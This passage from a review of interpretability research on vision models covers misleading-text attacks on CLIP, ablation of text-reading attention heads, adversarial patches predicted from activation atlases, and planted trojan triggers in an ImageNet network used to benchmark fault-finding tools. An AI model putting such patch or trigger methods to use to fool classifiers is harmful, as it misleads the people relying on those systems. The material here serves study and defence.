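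The weakest step is the intervention. OpenAI says it made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing the piggy-bank unit to respond, but the team apparently did this by adding dollar signs to the picture, which changes many other units too. A direct test would hold the piggy-bank unit at its usual level while the dollar signs are present, and check whether the model classifies the picture as a dog again.

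In a related experiment on emotions, Goh and colleagues gave the model a blank image, artificially raised the activity of one unit, and found that the score for the matching emotion word rose. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that changing units tied to image content can remove concepts from a model's captions. Units like these can therefore affect answers, but neither result shows which units caused the piggy-bank error.

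Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming a colour when the picture contains the name of another colour. CLIP can't spend longer on a hard picture, and it made a great many errors on this task. People and CLIP evidently both process the word when it is irrelevant, but that doesn't show it interferes in the same way.

### Dyslexify

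Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) carried out the missing intervention in *Dyslexify*, on newer versions of CLIP that are transformers. These models divide a picture into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list, the class token, which they use for the final answer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between the lists. A head gives each patch a weight, called its attention, and adds the patches' information to the class token in proportion to these weights.

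The researchers wrote a wrong label on each picture in a set of 100 ImageNet categories. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify either the object or the written label from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, while information about the writing was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the last layer, the probes identified the written label more than 99 per cent of the time.

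To find the heads that supply the information about writing, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

$$T = \frac{\text{attention to patches with writing}}{\text{attention to all patches}}$$

If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the writing, 0.45 to the other patches and 0.25 to the class token itself, $T$ is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45), or 0.4. In the smallest model, a few heads had exceptionally high $T$ scores, all in the second half of the network. The probes identified the writing much better only after these heads.

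The researchers then switched off the heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by stopping them from adding anything to the class token. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading writing. They ended the procedure when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have dropped by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. They never switched off more than 10.1 per cent of a model's heads. The table shows the accuracy of three of the five models before and after, in per cent.

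| Model | Misleading writing, before | After | Ordinary pictures, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

The 22-point gain for ViT-G was the largest on this test. In these three models, switching off the heads closed 62 to 74 per cent of the gap between pictures with and without misleading writing. The writing covers part of the object, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

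The largest drop on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, for ViT-L at identifying aircraft. The same model dropped 1.2 points on food, and all the other drops were below one point. The repaired models also use writing less when it is helpful, so Hufe and colleagues recommend them only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of recognising text.

Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers left a head switched off only if this helped the model with misleading writing. Better evidence comes from other collections. The researchers had chosen the heads using text added by computer, but accuracy still rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of real photographs with misleading labels. The method also worked on a model that classifies skin lesions. Misleading writing had reduced its accuracy by up to 22 per cent, and switching off heads raised its accuracy on images with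 such writing by up to 19.3 per cent.

Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the heads' attention instead of switching the heads off. They set the share of attention that each head gave to the class token to $\alpha$, and divided the remaining $1-\alpha$ among the patches in their usual proportions. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the effect of the writing, and lowering it strengthened the effect. This is more convincing evidence than removal alone, because damage to a network can easily reduce an effect but is less likely to strengthen it in a controlled way.

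Writing in an image probably also affects CLIP's answers through parts other than these heads. In one of the three sets of real photographs, switching off heads raised ViT-L's accuracy to only 60.6 per cent, while a different defence, which trains an addition to CLIP's text input, raised it to 82.8. The heads may also pass on information about words that other parts have already recognised. Hufe and colleagues warn that models such as LLaVA use the patches' information directly, so writing could still affect these models after the heads are switched off.

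### From the inside to a predicted error

Researchers can also begin inside a network, before they know of any failure. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through a convolutional network called InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random place in each photograph. They arranged similar activations close together on a map, divided the map into squares and averaged the activations in each square. For each average, a program then generated an image that would produce it.

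The resulting activation atlas shows which combinations of activity commonly occur in the network. To estimate how much a square supports a label, the researchers multiplied each activation $h_i$ by how fast the label's score $S$ rises with it:

$$\text{support} \approx \sum_i h_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_i}$$

The researchers then compared pairs of similar categories. Among the squares that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one also strongly supported "baseball". They inferred that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark", and when they used a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

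Carter and colleagues tested ten such pasted pictures on 1,000 photographs each. The pictures changed the network's answer to the predicted category about two times in five, or about half the time when placed in the best corner at the best size. The researchers also pasted in patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the photograph. They acknowledge that they tested only one network and that many comparisons revealed no usable patch. The success rate therefore applies to promising predictions, not to every prediction that could be drawn from the atlas.

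Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made similar predictions from single units. They worked with a network that classifies scenes, and looked for a logical description of where each unit in its last hidden layer responded most strongly. One unit's description was "water or river, and not blue". The score for a description is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit responds and the description applies}}{\text{area where either is true}}$$

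One unit that contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When the researchers made the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", as did the answers of several other networks. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room" in only some of the networks.

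Mu and Andreas take an error that several networks share as a sign of bias in the training pictures, and an error that doesn't transfer to other networks as a quirk of one network. That seems reasonable here, because all the networks learned from the same collection of scenes. Checking whether errors transfer also separates adversarial examples based on real patterns from those that fool only one network.

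Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used a program to describe units in ordinary language, which allows descriptions such as "dog faces and cupcakes". They repeated the pasted-picture tests of Mu and Andreas on units whose descriptions combined very different things, and reached similar conclusions.

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted an image generator until it produced a patch that made a network classify bees as flies. They didn't need to describe any of the network's units to do this. Adjusting pixels directly usually produces patterns that people can't describe, but this patch contained coloured circles. The researchers therefore pasted a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, onto a photograph of a bee. The network's classification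 changed from "bee", with 55 per cent confidence, to "fly", with 97 per cent.

### Why a confirmed prediction counts for more

Somebody who saw only the bee with the traffic light could have invented many explanations, such as the colours, the dark rectangle or the covered wing. As calculated earlier, if an investigator tries 20 irrelevant cues, and each has a 1-in-20 chance of passing the test, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Even if the right explanation were certain to pass, a pass would therefore favour the idea that it was among the 20 cues, rather than that all 20 were irrelevant, by only $1/0.64$, or about 1.6 to 1.

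To test an explanation, researchers specify in advance which object they will paste into a picture and which label they expect the network to give. Suppose pasting a baseball into pictures of whales changes the label to "shark" in 40 per cent of them if the explanation is right and in 1 per cent if it is wrong. A single success is then 40 times as likely if the explanation is right as if it is wrong.

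This evidence is stronger if the error would rarely occur anyway, so the experimenter has to measure how often it does. In one control, Casper and colleagues pasted small pictures of the target category onto random photographs, and the network's average confidence in that category was 0.24 per cent. Pasting in an object therefore rarely produces a particular label by accident, at least with pictures of that size.

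Predictions lose this advantage if researchers try dozens and report only those that work. They should also report the failures, as Carter and colleagues did when they noted that pasting noodles onto frying pans was less effective at producing the label "wok".

### Can the tools find a planted fault?

With an ordinary network, nobody knows the full list of its heuristics, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has missed one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting 12 faults, known as trojans, in a network trained on ImageNet. They did so by training it further with a small share of altered or relabelled pictures. The faults were of three kinds:

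- Patches, such as a smiley-face emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Styles, such as an elephant-skin texture over the whole picture that made it answer "ice cream".
- Natural features, such as a fork in the scene that made it answer "cicada".

The researchers tested nine tools that generate or select images to show what triggers a given answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to choose the real trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, they recognised it about 42 per cent of the time.

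Combining all nine tools improved results slightly, but not significantly. No tool helped people find the styles. Images showing what inner units respond to were less useful than images made for the output label. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many units, and that the individual units also respond to many irrelevant things. If so, searching single units for a heuristic may fail to find it.

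Attribution maps did badly even with an easier task. The researchers gave 16 attribution methods pictures containing a planted patch and checked whether the maps highlighted it. Most struggled to beat a program that only marks edges. A map that highlights a plausible region may therefore reflect the picture's contrast more than the features the network used, so it needs a check such as the test with edited horse pictures.

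*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest for better methods, in which one entry set a new record on the original 12 faults. Competitors also had to identify the triggers of four secret faults, using any method but without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

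One of the entries that found all four was Angus Nicolson's, which *TextCAVs* (2024) describes. It uses CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v$ in the faulty network's activations. It then measures how quickly the score for a label, such as "drum", rises in that direction:

$$\text{sensitivity} = v \cdot \nabla_a S_{\text{drum}}$$

Here $\nabla_a S_{\text{drum}}$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. Many words will have high sensitivity for ordinary reasons, as "stick" might for a drum. The automated version of the method therefore looks for words that affect the faulty network much more than a normal network trained on the same task. This comparison helps a lot, but researchers looking for a natural shortcut often won't have a network without that shortcut to compare against.

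Across the two studies, people found every patch and natural feature with at least one tool, but the styles remained hard to find. Either the tools don't show them clearly or people have trouble recognising them. Shortcuts that depend on texture could be similarly difficult. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so Casper and colleagues expect that real ones may be much harder to find.

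### Sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas judged that 31 per cent of 128 sampled units did so, and Goh and colleagues found that 18 per cent of 50 units in CLIP did. Switching off such a unit to remove one heuristic will also affect others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these mixtures. It takes the activations $a$ from one layer, describes them with a longer list of features $f$, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Training adjusts it to make this sum small:

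$$\lVert a - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction of length 1 in the layer's activations, and $f_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few features for any one image.

For example, suppose unit 1 responds to clean rooms and igloos, and unit 2 responds to snow and igloos. The directions are (1, 0) for a clean room, (0, 1) for snow, and (0.71, 0.71) for an igloo. If a picture gives activations of (2, 2), the autoencoder could describe it as a clean room of strength 2 plus snow of strength 2, for a total of 4, or as an igloo of strength 2.83. The autoencoder favours the igloo description because it has the smaller total.

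Removing the igloo feature from this picture then subtracts (2, 2) from the activations. The igloo feature should be inactive in a picture of an ordinary clean room, which has activations of (2, 0), so removing it changes nothing there. Switching off unit 1 would also prevent the igloo error, but it would stop the network from recognising clean rooms.

Hufe and colleagues list a 2025 method by Joseph and colleagues, which uses a sparse autoencoder, among the existing defences of CLIP against misleading writing in images. That method requires training the autoencoder first, whereas Dyslexify only switches off existing attention heads.

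The separation is a guess that favours the fewest active features. A real clean room with snow outside the window could also produce activations of (2, 2), and the autoencoder would represent it as an igloo. A feature with a convincing name therefore needs to be tested in the same way as a unit, by changing it and checking whether the predicted errors appear or disappear.

### When an intervention misleads

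Several parts of a network may carry the same heuristic. Suppose two units can each pass on information about a written word, and the next layer uses only the higher of their activations. If both have an activation of 5, the next layer still uses 5 when either one is switched off, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair can reveal the effect, but 300 units form 44,850 pairs.

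Hernandez and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten categories, with the correct label written in the corner of half the training pictures. When they tested it on pictures with random labels written on them, its accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without the misleading writing. Their program described 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as responding to text, which made those units candidates for the source of the errors.

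Deleting just 13 of the units picked out using the descriptions raised accuracy by 4.9 points, or 44 per cent of the accuracy lost to the writing. When the researchers chose from all the units by the same procedure, without using the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point. So the descriptions identified relevant units. But the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide how many units to delete, and when they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points.

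A concept may also have no unit of its own. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team could not find a "San Francisco" unit. They think the network encodes this as a direction in its activations or in some more complicated form. Failing to find a unit for a heuristic is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

Farah's worry about brain damage also applies here, since switching off a unit may change the answer only because later layers receive unfamiliar input. A less disruptive test is to replace the unit's activation with its value for the same picture without the writing. If this restores the right answer, but doing the same to other units doesn't, the unit probably carries information about the writing.

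Even a loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures can be hard to interpret. ViT-L may have become worse at identifying aircraft because the heads also did something unrelated to text, or because aircraft often have writing on them and the model lost a useful cue. Blurring the writing in the test pictures would help separate these explanations. If the heads only helped the model use text, disabling them should then make little difference.

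Descriptions of units only partly match what the units do. In Mu and Andreas's study, the best descriptions scored an average of 0.059 with a single concept and 0.099 with up to ten. If the two areas are equally large, a score of 0.099 means only 18 per cent of each overlaps with the other. The descriptions also covered only the strongest 0.5 per cent of each unit's responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that this leaves out most of what a unit does, and propose describing several ranges of activation separately. A unit that responds most strongly to igloos might respond weakly to many other things, and those weaker responses could still affect the network's answer.

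## What do illusions reveal about models that describe or generate images?

A vision-language model can describe how a picture looks, which an ordinary classifier can't do. But its answers are hard to interpret, because its training text almost certainly includes explanations of famous illusions. If it answers that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, it may have computed this from the image, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated what people write about it. The correct answer, that the lines are equal in length, could also be memorised.

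Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes how the computer engineer Dimitris Papailiopoulos informally tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. The model's answers matched what people see, even for a new photograph of sashimi that looks pink to people despite a blue filter. The photograph had never been online, so the answer could not have come from earlier exposure to it, but it could still have relied on the fact that sashimi is usually pink. A filtered object with no usual colour would be a better test.

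### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, paired each of ten illusions with a lookalike that had no illusory effect. In one lookalike, the shafts of the Müller-Lyer arrows really did differ greatly in length. Another showed an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the lookalikes as illusions. They also described some plain control pictures as illusions.

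Ullman interpreted the models' open-ended answers by himself and tested no people. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, used fixed answer options and checked their pictures with 52 participants. They asked two questions about each picture, such as which circle is bigger and which circle appears bigger. The answers differ for a genuine Ebbinghaus figure, where the circles are the same size, but match for a fake one, where the circle that looks bigger really is bigger.

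GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 per cent of the genuine illusions (21 of 28), compared with 62.5 per cent for people. But it got both right for only 3 of the 21 corresponding fakes, while people got every fake right. For 17 of the others, GPT-4o was right about the appearance but wrong about the actual property, often claiming that two different circles were the same size. Claude 3.5 made this error on 16 of 17 fakes.

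The researchers then removed the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles, but kept the real difference. GPT-4o now answered both questions correctly for 11 of the 21 pictures, so those parts had caused many of its errors. Claude 3.5 did so for only 2 of 17, so recognising a famous figure can't easily explain its failures.

Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 may have been poor at recognising unusual abstract pictures, but it gave the right answer about appearance for the other 15 pictures, so it had apparently detected the difference. The wording of the question seems a likelier cause, because the instruction to judge the actual property "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you" hints that appearances are misleading.

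### Making the illusory difference real

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions and on versions altered so that the correct answer was reversed. They also made matching plain pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered both a question such as "are they the same?" and its opposite. The table shows the percentage of points that four of the models scored.

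| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Plain original | Plain altered | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average about 48 per cent across the original and altered illusions, but their errors are completely different. GPT-5 almost always gave the answer that is right for the famous figure. The last column compares the size of each model's change in accuracy on illusions with the change on plain pictures:

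$$R = \frac{|\text{original illusion} - \text{altered illusion}|}{|\text{plain original} - \text{plain altered}|}$$

For GPT-5, $R$ is 87.3/44.3, or 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding the image, and a value below 1 as a sign of weak visual processing. The second interpretation is unreliable because models can have a low $R$ for different reasons. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low $R$ because it did badly on both kinds of illusion picture. Haiku has a low $R$ because altering the illusions hardly affected its accuracy, which Sun and colleagues themselves take as a sign that it relied on the image.

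GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the plain altered pictures, which contained no famous illusion. Weak image encoding or a general preference for answering "same" could therefore explain some of its errors on the altered illusions, but not the whole drop to 4.5 per cent.

On size illusions, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by 64 percentage points but lowered it on originals by 84, leaving it at 16 per cent or less. Sun and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the model can detect the difference when it stops relying on memory. But a model that had begun to compare the sizes properly would have done well on both, so the instruction seems mostly to have switched its answer from "same" to "different".

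Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, let Gemini Flash models draw on the pictures and crop them before answering. To check whether a line was bent, the model would draw a straight line at the same height, usually in the right place, but then often answer that a visibly curved line was straight. Wang and Wang attribute this to the training data, because nearly all the illusion-like pictures online are genuine illusions. That is plausible, but the model may still have failed to detect the curve, since it needs to know only a line's position to draw another beside it.

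### Answering from the familiar type of picture

These failures suggest that the models identify the type of picture and answer with what is usually true of that type. If so, they should also make errors on pictures that have nothing to do with illusions. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, using pictures such as three-legged birds, five-legged dogs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly identified and counted everything in a set of unaltered pictures. Their accuracy averaged 17 per cent on the altered pictures, and was 1 per cent on birds with an extra leg. On the altered pictures, 76 per cent of their answers were the familiar number or fact that the researchers had predicted.

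The direction of the errors makes this good evidence for the heuristic, because a model that simply couldn't count legs should sometimes have answered "four" for a three-legged bird. The resolution of the pictures also made little difference, which suggests that the errors weren't just due to a lack of visual detail. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on the altered logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, similar to the way written labels mislead CLIP.

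Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. Vo and colleagues infer that the background had made the familiar answer more likely, though removing it may also have made the legs and stripes easier to pick out.

The heuristic may not depend on memories of particular things. Vo and colleagues also drew new grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models had never seen these grids, but for that cell they often gave the number that the surrounding pattern predicted. They may therefore fill in whatever the context suggests.

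### How answers change with the instruction

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking off and on. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Some showed the usual illusion, some reversed the parts that cause it, and some left those parts out or made them ineffective. The models answered questions about every picture under eight instructions:

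1. a false statement that the side opposite the illusion is larger, followed by a question about which side looks larger;
2. a neutral question about how the picture looks;
3. the same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances;
4. a question about what is physically true;
5. a question about appearance, after telling the model that the picture is an illusion;
6. the same, after telling it the kind of illusion;
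7. the same, after telling it the illusion's name;
8. the same, after telling it the true answer.

The models gave 460,800 answers. They rarely gave the illusory answer when Watanabe asked what was physically true, but gave it more often when the question was about appearance. The warning reduced illusory answers to the appearance question, especially with thinking turned on, but naming the illusion or stating the truth did not.

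| Model | Illusory answers, physical question | Illusory answers, appearance question after the truth | $D$ after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

For the 13 illusions that involve comparing two sides, $D$ is the proportion of answers favouring the illusory side, among all answers that chose a side. A model that always answers "top" gets 0.5, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the bottom. Haiku without thinking gave many illusory answers, but its choice of side barely depended on the picture. A model can pick a side at random when a question such as "even so, which line looks longer?" invites it to choose.

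Sonnet's choices did follow the picture, even after it was falsely told that one side was larger. It mostly chose the illusory side when the picture contained an illusion. Without an illusion, it named the side it had been told was larger in 84 per cent of the answers that chose a side.

For five figures, though, these 2026 models again followed the familiar-type heuristic, giving the illusory answer even when the effect was absent. They reported a triangle in at least 90 per cent of answers about a Kanizsa figure whose corner pieces faced outwards and so did not form one.

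The correct answers to the physical question are weaker evidence than they seem that a model examined the pictures carefully. In the illusions that compare two sides, the correct answer was always "same", so a model could have remembered it. Sonnet detected a real 10 per cent difference at least 99 per cent of the time, but the pictures with that difference lacked the parts that cause the illusion. Watanabe's set had no pictures like the altered illusions of Sun and colleagues, which combine a real difference with a familiar figure.

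A high $D$ also doesn't show that a line looks longer to the model in the way it does to a person. A model could find the outward fins, apply the rule that people see that line as longer, and answer correctly for both the usual and the reversed figure. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't separate a human-like effect from learned descriptions of how such figures look. If the experimenter changes parts of the picture, a model's verbal answers can therefore show which of those parts it used, but they are poor evidence that its visual processing distorted anything. Performance on a one-word question may also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Because wording affects the results so much, *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) averages its measurements over 25 versions of the prompt.

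### Illusions the models are unlikely to know

In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of memory by collecting 650 real-world photographs that mislead people. The best models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, answered 61 and 59 per cent of the questions correctly. The photographs were hard for models in mid-2026, but the scores don't show why, because they combine detecting, describing and explaining what is in a picture.

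*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a single obscure illusion that four models failed to name in 80 attempts. A short sloping line points towards the top dot in a column of 11. On average, 131 people judged that the line, if extended, would meet the column between the fourth and fifth dots from the top. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also answered too low, and gave the correct dot in only 2 of 299 trials.

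The correct dot was at the very top of the column, so any wrong answer had to be too low. This could make the models appear to share the human error, even without a memory to explain it. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is correct and 10 is the largest possible error, always choosing the middle dot would score 5. Three of the models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 7.8, which a preference for the middle can't explain. The researchers say future tests should place the correct dot in the middle of the column.

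In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's output could identify the target dot with an average error of 0.7 dots, while the model's own answers were off by four to six. The encoder's output therefore contained the necessary information, which is evidence against weak image encoding as the cause of this model's errors.

The researchers then estimated which digit ranked highest at each of the 64 layers in the language part of the model. The correct "1" ranked highest in the middle layers, but "5" replaced it in later layers. They conclude that the late layers impose a human-like bias learned from people's descriptions. However, the middle layers might commonly default to "1", whatever the line points to. Repeating the test with a line aimed at the fourth dot would check this, and changing the late layers' activity would show whether they cause the error.

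### Reading a bias from a generator's own error score

Researchers can test image generators without asking them questions. Many generators learn by removing noise. A training program adds random noise to a picture, the model predicts that noise, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. A picture that fits the patterns in the training data should tend to have a lower loss.

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, used this loss to test 25 image and video generators on the Thatcher illusion. For a generator that predicts noise, the loss for a picture $x$ is

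$$L(x) = \text{average of } \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x, \epsilon, t) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's prediction of it, and $t$ sets how much noise there is. The average covers many amounts and samples of noise. On its own, $L$ mostly reflects how complicated the picture is, and it had little relation to how natural people found the pictures. Fukiage therefore subtracted the loss for the original face from the loss for its Thatcherised version:

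$$u = L(\text{altered}) - L(\text{original})$$

If the loss is 0.210 for the original face and 0.216 for the altered one, then $u$ is 0.006, which means the altered face is slightly less typical for the model. The test involves no questions, so the model can't simply repeat a description of the illusion. If the training data included Thatcherised faces, that should lower their loss and so reduce the effect.

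Fukiage used 140 faces, both upright and upside down, and had people rate how natural each picture looked. To compare people with models, Fukiage divided each set of differences by its standard deviation. Thatcherising a face lowered people's ratings by 2.73 standard deviations when the face was upright and 1.09 when it was upside down. For the five generators closest to people, it increased the loss by 2.44 and 0.91 respectively.

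The loss differences also correlated with people's ratings of individual faces, with a median of 0.75 across the 25 models. Much of that correlation came from the difference between upright and upside-down faces, and within each orientation it was only 0.41. One family of generators trained only on ImageNet also showed the correlation, so it doesn't require a special collection of faces or training on people's preferences.

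These results show a human-like pattern, but the generators might not be responding to how the features relate to the face. Flipping an eye can leave mismatched edges or shading, which might add 1.7 to the loss whether the face is upright or upside down. Suppose an upside-down eye is also less typical than an upright one in any face, and that this adds 0.8. Flipping the eyes would then add 2.5 in upright faces but only 0.9 in upside-down ones, where it makes the eyes upright and so removes the 0.8. These totals are close to what Fukiage found. Obvious editing faults are an unlikely explanation, because standard measures of image quality barely tracked people's ratings, but subtler faults could remain. Replacing the eyes with another person's, the right way up, would show how much the editing itself adds to the loss.

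Fukiage also tested inconsistent lighting in computer-generated scenes, where the match with people was weaker (median correlation 0.33). Both people and generators detected a wrong shadow more easily for a teapot than for an object without a clear direction. People strongly disliked reflections of the wrong colour, but the generators hardly responded to them.

Image generators may have simpler illusions too. *The Art of Deception* (2024) reports that when researchers run an illusion backwards through diffusion models, which learn by removing noise, the models shift its brightness and colour in the same direction that people see.

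### Errors that people don't make

In their review, Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of error that they think have no human counterpart. One is sensitivity to tiny pixel changes, which adversarial examples exploit. Such changes made a captioning model describe two bears as two sheep in a field, and a parrot as a statue holding a bird.

The other is hallucination, in which a model confidently describes something that isn't in the picture. Yang and colleagues attribute this to expectations from language overriding the image, and contrast it with people, who tend to hedge when unsure. Hallucination seems less clearly unique to machines, because people also see things that aren't there when the context suggests them, as in the "flying carpet" pictures of objects that seem to float. The familiar-type heuristic could explain an invented object that usually appears in that kind of scene, but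 not one unrelated to the scene.
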